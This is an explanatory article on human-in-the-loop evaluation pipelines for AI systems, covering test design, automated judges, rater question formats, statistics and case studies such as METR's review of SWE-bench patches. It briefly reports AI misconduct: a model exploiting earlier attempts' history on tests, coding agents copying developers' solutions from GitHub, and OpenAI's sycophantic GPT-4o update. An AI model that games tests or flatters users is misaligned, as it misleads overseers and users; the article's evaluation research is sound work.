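# Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation Pipelines for AI Systems: Infrastructure and Methodology

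## What human-in-the-loop evaluation is and how a pipeline works

Human-in-the-loop evaluation measures how well an AI system works by having people make some of the judgments and software make the rest. A pipeline is a reusable setup for doing this, made up of test questions, programs that put them to the AI system, automatic scorers, people who grade some of the outputs, and statistical methods that turn the grades into a figure with a margin of error. Companies use these figures to decide whether to release a new version of a chatbot, and researchers use them to compare models.

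Human-in-the-loop evaluation relies on people because much of what AI systems produce has no answer key. A program can check a sum, but judging whether a paragraph of advice is correct takes someone who knows the subject. Human review is also slow and expensive, so the usual pipeline is a hybrid. As *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes it, automated scorers run continuously, and human reviewers periodically audit samples or refine the scoring criteria.

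In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page, which the reply linked to, ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence for or against any testing method. But the answer was fluent and plausible, and only a reader with the fare policy at hand could have caught the error.

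The basic vocabulary fits in one table, with that refund answer or a close relative of it as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One unit to evaluate: a task or prompt together with the output or outputs to judge | A question about a late bereavement refund and the chatbot's reply make one item. |
| Rater | A person who judges outputs; an expert rater has professional knowledge of the subject | Anyone can rate whether the reply is polite, but a fares specialist is an expert rater on whether it is right. |
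| Human label | One rater's recorded judgment of one item | The specialist marks the reply "wrong". |
| Rubric | A written list of criteria for scoring an output | One line reads "states that the customer must apply before travelling". |
| Pairwise comparison | A judgment of which of two outputs is better | A rater reads replies from the old and the new chatbot and picks the new one. |
| Win rate | The share of pairwise comparisons that a system wins | With 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties, the new chatbot's win rate is 55% counting ties in the total and 61% leaving them out. |
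| Check item | An item with a known answer, hidden in the queue to test raters | One reply in fifty is a reply that the fares department already knows to be wrong. |
| Inter-rater agreement | How often, or how far beyond chance, raters give the same judgment on the same item | Two specialists give the same verdict on 90 replies out of 100. |
| Automated judge | A language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person | A model reads the reply beside the fare policy and returns "pass" or "fail". |
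| Calibration sample | Items that both people and the automated judge have scored, used to measure the judge's error | Specialists score 300 replies that the judge has also scored. |
| Escalation | Sending an item from automatic scoring to a person | The judge returns "unknown", so the reply goes to a specialist. |
| Agent run | The full record of an AI agent's steps, tool calls and results on one task | The log shows a booking lookup, a policy lookup and a refund. |
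| Reliability | Whether repeating the measurement gives the same result | Tuesday's rerun gives Monday's pass rate. |
| Validity | Whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture | Chatbots that do better on the refund test also mislead fewer real customers. |
| Saturation | The point at which leading models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them | Four chatbots each pass 49 or 50 of the 50 refund questions. |

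### One answer, stage by stage

Suppose an airline has a new chatbot built on a language model and wants to know whether to release it. We will follow one customer question, which is roughly Moffatt's: "I have already flown to a funeral. Can I still claim the bereavement fare?"

The airline first has to add the question to its test set, which it can build from bug reports and old conversations with names and booking details removed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineering teams, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, because early changes to a product have effects large enough to show in a small sample. Two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a good task. The set also needs both customers who are owed a refund and customers who are not, since a chatbot that refused everybody would pass a test made up only of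 improper claims. Past failures can show whether old bugs have come back, but the airline needs a random sample of its conversations to measure how often customers in general get a wrong answer.

Next, the software puts the same question to the chatbot several times, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Each run starts clean so that the chatbot can't use information left over from earlier ones. Anthropic's engineers found their model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the history of earlier attempts. Where a real customer would ask follow-up questions, a second language model can play the customer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. Its main rule for the simulated customer is to raise everything the original customer wanted and nothing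 else, because a simulator that drifts onto another subject can make the chatbot look better or worse than it is. The software saves the whole exchange and the final state of the database, since the chatbot can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database shows no refund.

Automatic scoring comes next. In an illustrative refund task, Anthropic uses code for everything code can check, namely whether the refund is in the database, whether it is within the permitted amount, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, and whether the conversation stayed under ten turns. A language model judge grades empathy, clarity and whether the answer rests on the company's policy. Code can check little in the funeral question, since the right answer is a refusal and no money moves, so the judge has to grade the answer and needs the fare policy to do so. Luo and Gao keep all such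 facts in a single versioned store so that two judges cannot grade the same conversation against different policies. They also record whether the model or the business was responsible for a failure, because engineers have to fix a model that contradicts a policy it was given but cannot fix a failure caused by the business never supplying the policy.

A sample of conversations now goes to human reviewers. In Luo and Gao's procedure, the first reviewer labels each one without seeing the judge's verdict, so the verdict can't influence the label. If the two agree, their shared verdict is the final label. If they differ, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. The same queue also contains unmarked check items. Sending only disputed items to the stronger reviewer saves that reviewer's time, but it can miss errors that the judge and first reviewer share. If both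 treat the 90-day rule as correct, the conversation never reaches the stronger reviewer, and only an audit that includes agreed items will find the mistake.

Other teams collect several labels for every item and combine them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, does this. Three operations analysts each gave a yes-or-no label with a written explanation, and the majority decided. If two analysts mark the funeral answer wrong and one marks it right, it is recorded as wrong. The vote discards the dissenting label, but Gupta and colleagues still used the explanations, feeding them to a program that rewrites the automated judge's instructions.

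Then comes the estimate. Say (the numbers are invented) that raters judge 400 randomly chosen answers from the new chatbot and pass 340 of them, or 85%. With *p* for the pass rate and *n* for the number of answers, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here runs from 81.5% to 88.5%. If the old chatbot passed 81% of a separate 400, the gain is 4 points with an interval from about −1 to +9, and the airline cannot yet say that the new version is better at all. The arithmetic is easy and often missing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

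That interval accounts only for sampling error. If an automated judge did most of the scoring, the judge adds its own error, which the calibration sample measures. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy assistant for students, human raters gave the assistant an average of 1.240 out of 2 for correctness, and the automated judge gave it 1.442. Reporting only the judge's score would have overstated the assistant's correctness by about a tenth of the scale, relative to the human ratings.

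The estimate then determines which versions are tested on customers. Nubank gives a small share of traffic (1% to 5%) to each new version whose offline scores hold steady or improve, and compares it with the existing version on live measures, such as how likely customers are to recommend the service. Among the versions of its card-delivery agent that went live, the ones with the largest falls in offline failures, 20 to 25 points, also had the largest rise in the recommendation score, 37 points. This is encouraging, but Nubank didn't test versions whose offline scores fell, so nobody knows how customers would have rated them.

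Auditing continues after release because products, policies and customers change. Luo and Gao's panel of automated judges had been in production for over a year when their system was first audited on live conversations. Although every component had looked acceptable by itself, the panel was no better than chance at spotting failures that were the chatbot's own fault. It scored −0.022 on their scale, which is the share of real failures caught minus the share of sound conversations wrongly flagged. The score was 0.550 in the last audit they report, but the guidelines, judges, rater training and audit sample had all changed in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

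An audit may also expose an ambiguity in the written standard. Luo and Gao then revise the guideline and treat the result as a new release of the measurement. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) is stricter and allows only the judge to change once the human labelling protocol is final. This prevents anyone from closing the gap between judge and raters by redefining the labels, but it also leaves any mistake in the standard uncorrected.

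### Reliable and wrong

A team can do all of this carefully and still measure the wrong thing, because a test can be reliable without being valid. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating human–AI systems, breaks reliability into stability over time, consistency across versions of a test, and consistency among its parts.

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, provided a clean example. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, scored an agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it ought to be in. In some of the airline tasks the customer wants a refund on a ticket that does not allow one, so the correct final state is the starting state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that does nothing whatever. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, ahead of an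 agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. It would pass the same 38% on every repeat, which is as reliable as a measurement gets, and it had shown no ability to apply a refund policy. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, now warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since revised them. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a do-nothing score beside the real ones, which costs almost nothing. A person reading a few of the passing runs would have found the fault about as fast.

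Measurement theory, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises it, separates random error from systematic error. Adding raters and items reduces only the random error. Repeating that airline test a thousand times would give a very precise 38%, with the same systematic error.

Evidence of validity therefore has to come from outside the scores, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the traditional kinds. For the refund test, content validity depends on whether the questions cover the whole policy or just the parts that are easy to mark. Criterion validity depends on whether the score tracks some external result, and Nubank's comparison of offline failures with customers' ratings is evidence of this. One can also check that the score rises and falls with related measures but not with unrelated ones, such as the length of the reply.

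### Approving actions and training models

One of the two other common meanings of "human in the loop" is oversight, in which a person approves an AI's actions, or takes over from it, while it works. For example, an employee might have to confirm a large refund that the agent proposes. Gupta and colleagues use the phrase both for their development process and for handoffs, in which the agent passes a customer to staff when it lacks data or confidence. Oversight is meant to get an individual customer's case right, whereas evaluation is meant to establish something about the system in general. Oversight records can be used in an evaluation, but they require care because staff mostly see the cases that were hard for the agent. A pass rate based on those cases understates the agent's quality, and one based on the cases it kept overstates it.

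The other meaning is feedback for training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals (some of them from human ratings) score the responses, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Labels used this way change the system, whereas labels in an evaluation should only measure it.

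The same labels are often used for both training and evaluation, because they are expensive to collect and are stored in the same format. Training can then push a model towards whatever raters reward, including their mistakes, and a test based on the same judgments will score those mistakes as improvements. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o for which it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates among the measures in a pre-release trial with a small group of users, and the results looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user response, then began withdrawing it three days later. The company's diagnosis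 is tentative because the update combined several changes. It also had no release test for sycophancy, which might have caught the problem.

The usual safeguard is to hold out some labels. Gupta and colleagues tuned their automated judges on 70% of the labelled conversations and reported accuracy on the other 30%, so a judge could not score well by memorising its examples. Holding out labels does not help when all the labels are biased in the same direction. To detect a shared bias, an evaluator needs a different kind of evidence, such as the unease of those expert testers.

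### From translation scores to automated judges

Much of the method comes from machine translation. For ALPAC, an American advisory committee that reported in 1966, trained raters scored translations from Russian for intelligibility on a nine-point scale without seeing the original. To score fidelity, they then read the original and rated how much information it added to the translation. The raters differed little, but the researchers advised using at least three or four. A US defence research programme that began in 1991 tried panels of professional translators but dropped them because it was too hard to gather the experts for a week and reach a consensus. It then used readers who did not know the source language to rate how much of the meaning the translations kept and how good the English was.

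Engineers who change a system every day cannot wait for human raters. BLEU, a metric from 2002, instead counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine's translation also appear in a professional one. Over a whole body of text, its scores tracked human judgment well. Single sentences are harder for word-overlap metrics. In the refund example, "You can apply for the fare after travelling" and "You cannot apply for the fare after travelling" share seven of their eight words but have opposite meanings. Meanwhile, human labels became cheap. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in 2005, and researchers began to buy judgments from strangers by the thousand.

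Starting in 2023, researchers used strong language models to grade open-ended answers from written instructions, in work such as G-Eval and MT-Bench. These models can distinguish "can" from "cannot", and they grade faster and more cheaply than crowd workers. But the early automated judges tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first, so teams that adopted them still needed human raters, who now checked the judge as well as the chatbot.

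## What people catch that automatic scoring misses

The plainest reason to keep human raters is that people's opinions are sometimes what a team wants to measure. If an airline asks whether customers find its chatbot polite, the customers' view settles the question, and an automated judge can only predict it. The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI research conference, added AI-written reviews to the human reviews of submitted papers, then surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews on several criteria, but that the AI reviews were longer than readers preferred. Nobody could have worked out the right length from the reviews alone, since it depends on how much people are willing to read.

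This reason applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The same survey also asked about technical accuracy, where a preference is only evidence, because readers can find a review accurate when it is wrong. Thumbs-up clicks misled OpenAI about its sycophantic update in the same way. Before collecting preferences, a team has to decide whether it wants to know what people like or to use that as a proxy for something else.

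### Requirements nobody wrote down

Tests and rubrics contain only the requirements that someone thought of and could write down. People who know the work can also apply requirements that were left out. Software is a good field for finding out how much this matters, because programs can test code and every large open-source project has maintainers who decide which changes to accept.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding agents, consists of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source projects. The agent writes a change to the code, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. It is tempting to read a score of 60% as meaning that the agent can resolve 60% of such issues. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked that reading with the projects' own maintainers.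 (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change. Merging it makes it part of the project.)

Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes by five models. The oldest model was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR assumed the maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic grader. This seems safe, since in a side check of 27 issues the grader had failed a good change on only one. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. They lacked their usual automatic checks, but knew that the changes had passed a grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

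The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected changes must have been close to mergeable, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way there. METR treated 68% as the practical ceiling and divided every acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

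After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of attempts, while the maintainers accepted about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

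How far can one trust the adjustment? Suppose a share *q* of an agent's changes really are good enough, and maintainers accept a good change 68% of the time and a bad one with probability *b*. If *m* is the acceptance rate they produce, then

$$\frac{m}{0.68} = q + \frac{b(1-q)}{0.68}$$

The adjusted score is therefore never lower than *q*. It corrects for good changes that maintainers reject by mistake but not for bad ones they accept by mistake, so if anything it overstates the agents' performance (assuming maintainers are no stricter with good AI code than with good human code). The ceiling is estimated from only 47 changes, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, and METR's error figures don't include this uncertainty. Recalculating with either end of that interval puts the gap at about 16 or 30 points, so the finding holds.

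The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points at scikit-learn to 43.1 at pytest. Only one pytest maintainer took part in the study, so the larger gap there could reflect either a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes were poor code, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the project or did not fix the problem. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more passing changes that the maintainers found did not work. Claude 4 Opus had fewer test failures and more changes whose only fault was code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on code quality. The refusals over conventions are the best evidence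 of unwritten requirements. When a passing change did not fix the problem, the maintainer had found a gap in the tests that another test could fill.

METR notes that the agents had one attempt each and couldn't revise their work after review, as human developers usually do. It thinks better prompting would likely remove many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. The study also doesn't establish whether the gap between maintainers' acceptance and the grader's score is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, but that difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release.

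The 24-point figure also measures agents from 2024 and 2025, so it is not a reliable estimate for current ones. Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects even gaps of two to ten times to close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark to measure leading models, citing contamination and test design, as Baker (2026) notes in *Passing tests are not enough*.

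METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 is an earlier, much smaller study whose reviewers were less independent, but it lists the faults in more detail. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The agent passed the human developers' tests, which it could not see, on 38% of the issues (±19 points). METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged none ready to merge.

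Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one did not correctly do what the issue asked. The staff estimated that a passing change would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the average issue. One of the 18 issues asked for a function that cuts a piece out of text without splitting an emoji in half. The developer's 26 test cases can show that the function cuts in the right places, but they do not assess its documentation.

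Once a person has pointed out these faults, a team could turn many of them into automatic checks. Programs already check formatting, and an automated judge could mark documentation against a rubric, though METR left open how well that would work. People would still have to notice that each requirement exists. Whether a change suits a project's design is harder to put in a rubric, so the maintainer probably has to keep judging that.

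### Checking the scorer

A scorer's mistakes do not show up in its own scores. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes the danger of having one model write both a program and its tests, since both may rest on the same false assumption. If that assumption is that an airline pays bereavement refunds after travel, the model will write a function that pays them and a test that passes when it does.

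In the August study, METR's staff read the passing runs to check whether the agent had cheated and found that in several it had located the human developer's own solution on GitHub. They threw those runs out. The tests could not have exposed this, because copied code works as well as original code.

So a scorer needs an outside check, but the check doesn't have to be a person. The do-nothing agent that exposed the fault in τ-bench's refund tasks was a very simple program. Sometimes a program also shows that the people were wrong.

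### Where programs do better than people

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the speed-up on the main workload by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked. The maintainers would have learned more from timing the program before and after the change than they did from reading it.

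A second example is weaker. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that people merged 73.5% of agents' refactorings, which are rewrites meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Many of the merged refactorings introduced new warnings from Pylint, which scans Python code for faults, but many such warnings are trivial, and the same changes often removed older ones. More worryingly, people merged some changes with new findings from Bandit, a security scanner, without any visible discussion of security.

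When a program can check the whole requirement, such as whether a list is in order, human raters may add only delay and a few errors. A proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal proof by machine, is more reliable on those steps than any reader, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

People are also inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Not all of this is noise, because standards may have shifted and the maintainers lacked their usual tools. But an automatic grader would have given the same verdict twice, and the one in the study passed all of the human-written changes.

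Merge decisions are also hard to interpret. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared acceptance rates for code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human changes, 76.3% of changes openly labelled as an agent's work, and 87.4% of changes by undisclosed agents. Within the same project, however, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, undisclosed agents' changes were 4.0 points less likely to be merged than human ones, and openly labelled changes were 10.4 points less likely. Merge rates alone cannot show whether reviewers are prejudiced against the label or the labelled work is worse.

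*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reached a similar view after a manual inspection of 717 agent changes. It concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent, since reviewers' comments and other people's repairs also affect the outcome. Still, most merged work seems to hold up. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that only 4.5% of merged agent changes needed a verified fix within 30 days, though that is 1.62 times the rate for human changes.

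### AI reviews against paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) tested whether AI can replace experts at criticising research manuscripts, a skilled task with no answer key. They used 134 human reports on 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a tailored prompt and web search.

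The main judge was another language model, GPT-5.5. It compared the human and AI reports on each manuscript in both orders, and a report won only if the model preferred it both times. The AI report won 132 of 134 pairs and the human report won none. In the other two, the verdict changed with the order. The AI's win rate is thus 98.5% counting the undecided pairs in the total and 100% leaving them out. (EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 of 134, without explanation.)

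Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that King and Worthington rewrote the human reports in the AI's style because AI judges may favour AI prose. The AI reports kept their advantage, and they also kept it among reports of similar length. Three former journal editors then each judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that one report in every pair came from a model, and they picked the AI report in 26 of 30 judgments.

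Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey a week after receiving their human reports, 65 rated them high or very high in quality. Former editors whom King and Worthington consulted informally called the reports among the best they had seen. The survey shows that the human reports in the comparison were strong, but it doesn't show which kind of report the authors preferred, because they rated only the human one.

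The three editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a report looked thorough and useful but were poorly placed to tell whether its criticisms were true. Dolan (2026) recounts in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI report in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it had the full manuscript. An audit of individual claims marked 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) as wrong for AI reports written without tools, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for human reports.

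Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays several objections from other scholars. The manuscripts were almost all quantitative, a language model produced the dimensions on which the judge compared the reports, and the editors may not have known the subjects. These objections limit how far the result generalizes, and the second is a reason to discount the scores on particular dimensions. None of them easily explains a margin of 132 to 0 together with a third of the error rate. King and Worthington say they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. They disclose that they created and run rapidPeer, though the result does little to promote it.

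Other comparisons are closer. *CMU Paper Reviewer* had expert scientists judge every separate point in the reviews, and reports that GPT-5.2, an older model, matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The choices of judge and model may each account for part of the difference.

### Which tasks still need people

People add little when a program can check everything that matters, as with arithmetic, the state of a database, the steps of a formal proof or the speed of a program on a fixed workload. They have to choose and test the check, but can then mostly leave it to run. People also add less and less to the search for errors in documents. King and Worthington's experts were well paid and well regarded, but made more mistakes than the model. For that kind of work, a pipeline may need people mainly to judge a small blind sample, as the editors did.

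People add a lot when the question is what people want, when the standard exists mainly in the habits of a profession or project, as it does for a maintainer deciding whether code is worth keeping, and when someone has to weigh importance. The AI reviewers at AAAI-26 had trouble ranking problems by how much they mattered. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, the Stanford researcher James Zou likewise rates AI as useful for finding errors and gaps but more limited in judging the relative significance of research. Turner similarly leaves feedback on a draft to AI but the decision about what to publish to an accountable editor.

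This difference persists with newer models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update on current models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), the models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check but were weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

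## Designing the question put to raters

The form of the question put to raters can change which system wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of improving a small language model, one based on ratings of single answers and the other on choices between two answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the choice-based method gained 11.2 points against a reference model and the rating-based method gained 5.3. When people instead rated each answer from 1 to 7, the choice-based method gained about 4 points and the rating-based method about 5. With 553 test prompts, a one-point difference is noise, so only a team that asked for choices would have declared a winner.

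### Judging one output at a time

A pass-or-fail question suits a decision with a real threshold, such as whether an airline could send a reply to a customer, but it doesn't record how far above or below that threshold the work falls. In METR's study, a pass rate alone would not have shown that some of the human changes the maintainers rejected were near misses. Two raters can also see the same fault and disagree about whether it is serious enough to fail the work.

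A numeric scale records how good or bad a rater finds an output, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgment, one rater's average on a five-point scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. If a harsh rater sees more of one system's work, that system looks worse than it is. The best protection is to have each rater score every system on the same items. Describing the points in words also helps. On the 0-to-6 scale used in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster et al., 2021), a 4 means that a translation keeps most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes, and a 2 means that it misses significant parts. Even then, the step from 2 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 6, although an average treats them as equal. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*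 (2022), a survey, cites evidence that treating the steps as equal makes real differences harder to detect.

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for judging translations, raters mark errors instead of giving a score. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a professional translator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. A minor error usually counts for 1 point, a major one for 5, and a passage too garbled to analyse for 25. *MQM-APE* (2024) gives the example "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" The rater marked "Please ask" as a major mistranslation and "situation" as a minor awkwardness, which makes 6 points under those weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking against the ability to tell systems apart. Anyone who disagrees with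 the weights can recompute the scores from the marked errors.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that repeating a text, errors included, doubles its MQM penalty although the translation is no worse. Freitag and colleagues reduced this effect by capping the errors at five per segment. Raters also mark errors inconsistently. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM raters to redo the same documents two months later, the new marks overlapped the old ones only 29% of the time. Their raters found 0.53 errors per segment, while an earlier group had found 3.37 in the same translations. Yet the two groups ranked 74 of 78 pairs of systems the same way. MQM scores from different raters are therefore hardly comparable, but scores from the same raters can be used to rank systems.

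Kocmi and colleagues' own method is simpler. Raters mark errors as major or minor, without categories, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view. The method matched the earlier group's ranking on as many pairs as MQM did. The average rater's median time per paragraph fell from 49 seconds to 34, and the raters needed no MQM training. However, without categories, developers no longer learn which kinds of error to fix. The test also covered only English to German.

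The choice of raters can matter more than the format of the question. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply both the 0-to-6 scale and MQM to ten English-to-German translations, three of them by people. The two formats gave the same ranking except for one swapped pair. Crowd workers using the 0-to-6 scale ranked one of the human translations below two machine ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, since each passage had one crowd rating and three professional ones, but it suggests checking whether the raters are the problem before redesigning the form.

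### Choosing between outputs

Raters do not need to share a scale to make pairwise comparisons. These comparisons work well when quality is easier to recognise than to define and the outputs differ only slightly. They cannot show whether either output is good, because raters will still pick one even if, for example, both answers about a refund are wrong.

A rubric shows which requirement an output missed, and other people can audit each line, but it covers only what its author listed. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubric scoring and pairwise comparison with 51 practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs at an excellent, good or intermediate level of analytical depth, precision and four other qualities, so that they had an intended order of quality to check against. The lawyers either compared outputs in pairs or scored them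 against a rubric written by legal experts. Pairwise choices, with no ties allowed, matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and guessing would give 50%. Rubric scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per judgment against 1.9 for pairwise comparison.

There are two reasons to discount this apparently large gap. First, the better and worse outputs earned the same points on about three-quarters of the line-by-line rubric comparisons. The rubrics may not have been written to score depth and nuance, which the instructions varied. Second, the better outputs were also longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker output in some pairs to make it the longer one, then asked lawyers who had taken part before to judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that length is associated with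 about 66% of the advantage over chance. If that share holds for the main result, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, not far above the rubrics, whose scores may also partly reflect length. Length need not be a bias here, because a longer legal memo may cover more of the difficult cases. Comparison is still the cheaper way to find out which output lawyers prefer, but a rubric is more useful for finding out why.

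The formats can also be combined. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats using the same translators: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations. Seeing two translations side by side made raters much more consistent in marking errors that both translations shared. For Chinese to English, the consistency score rose from 27% to 68%. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than ordinary MQM, and all three formats produced stable system rankings.

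Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer is worthwhile because it shows which labels are less reliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The study tested its models only on the strong preferences. An evaluation that did the same could exaggerate the gap between two systems, because it would discard the prompts on which they are close.

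Teams also have to decide whether to allow "about the same" as an answer. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and direct choices disagreed on about 59% of 500 comparisons. In most of those cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats picked opposite winners in 14% of all the comparisons. In the aesthetic study, some raters never declared a tie and one did so 25.7% of the time, so the guidelines should specify when a tie is the right answer.

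In a ranking task, a rater puts several outputs in order. Ordering five gives ten pairwise results, which is efficient for short texts, but with long ones the rater has to keep all five in mind. A forced order also suggests differences that may not exist. Because the ten results come from one person's reading of one prompt, they carry less information than ten separate comparisons. WMT, an annual translation competition, used rankings as its official measure for about a decade and replaced them with 0-to-100 scores in 2017.

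### Rewriting "helpful"

Suppose the airline asks raters to score replies to its bereavement question for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. One chatbot offers condolences and tells the customer to apply within 90 days. Another says only that bereavement fares are not available after travel. One rater gives the first reply a 5 because it is warm and offers a way forward. Another gives it a 1 because it is false. Both raters understand the word "helpful", so more training in using the scale would not make them agree. The airline has to decide what it wants to know, ask raters that, and show them the fare policy alongside the replies.

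| Question (yes or no) | Ruling for doubtful cases |
|---|---|
| Does the reply say that a customer who has already travelled cannot get the fare? | "Usually arranged before travel" counts as no, because the customer could still apply. |
| Does anything in the reply contradict the policy shown? | If yes, copy the sentence. |
| Does the reply offer a next step that the policy allows? | A link to the policy counts. A claim that staff would have to reject does not. |
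| Does the reply acknowledge the death? | "Sorry for your loss" is enough. |

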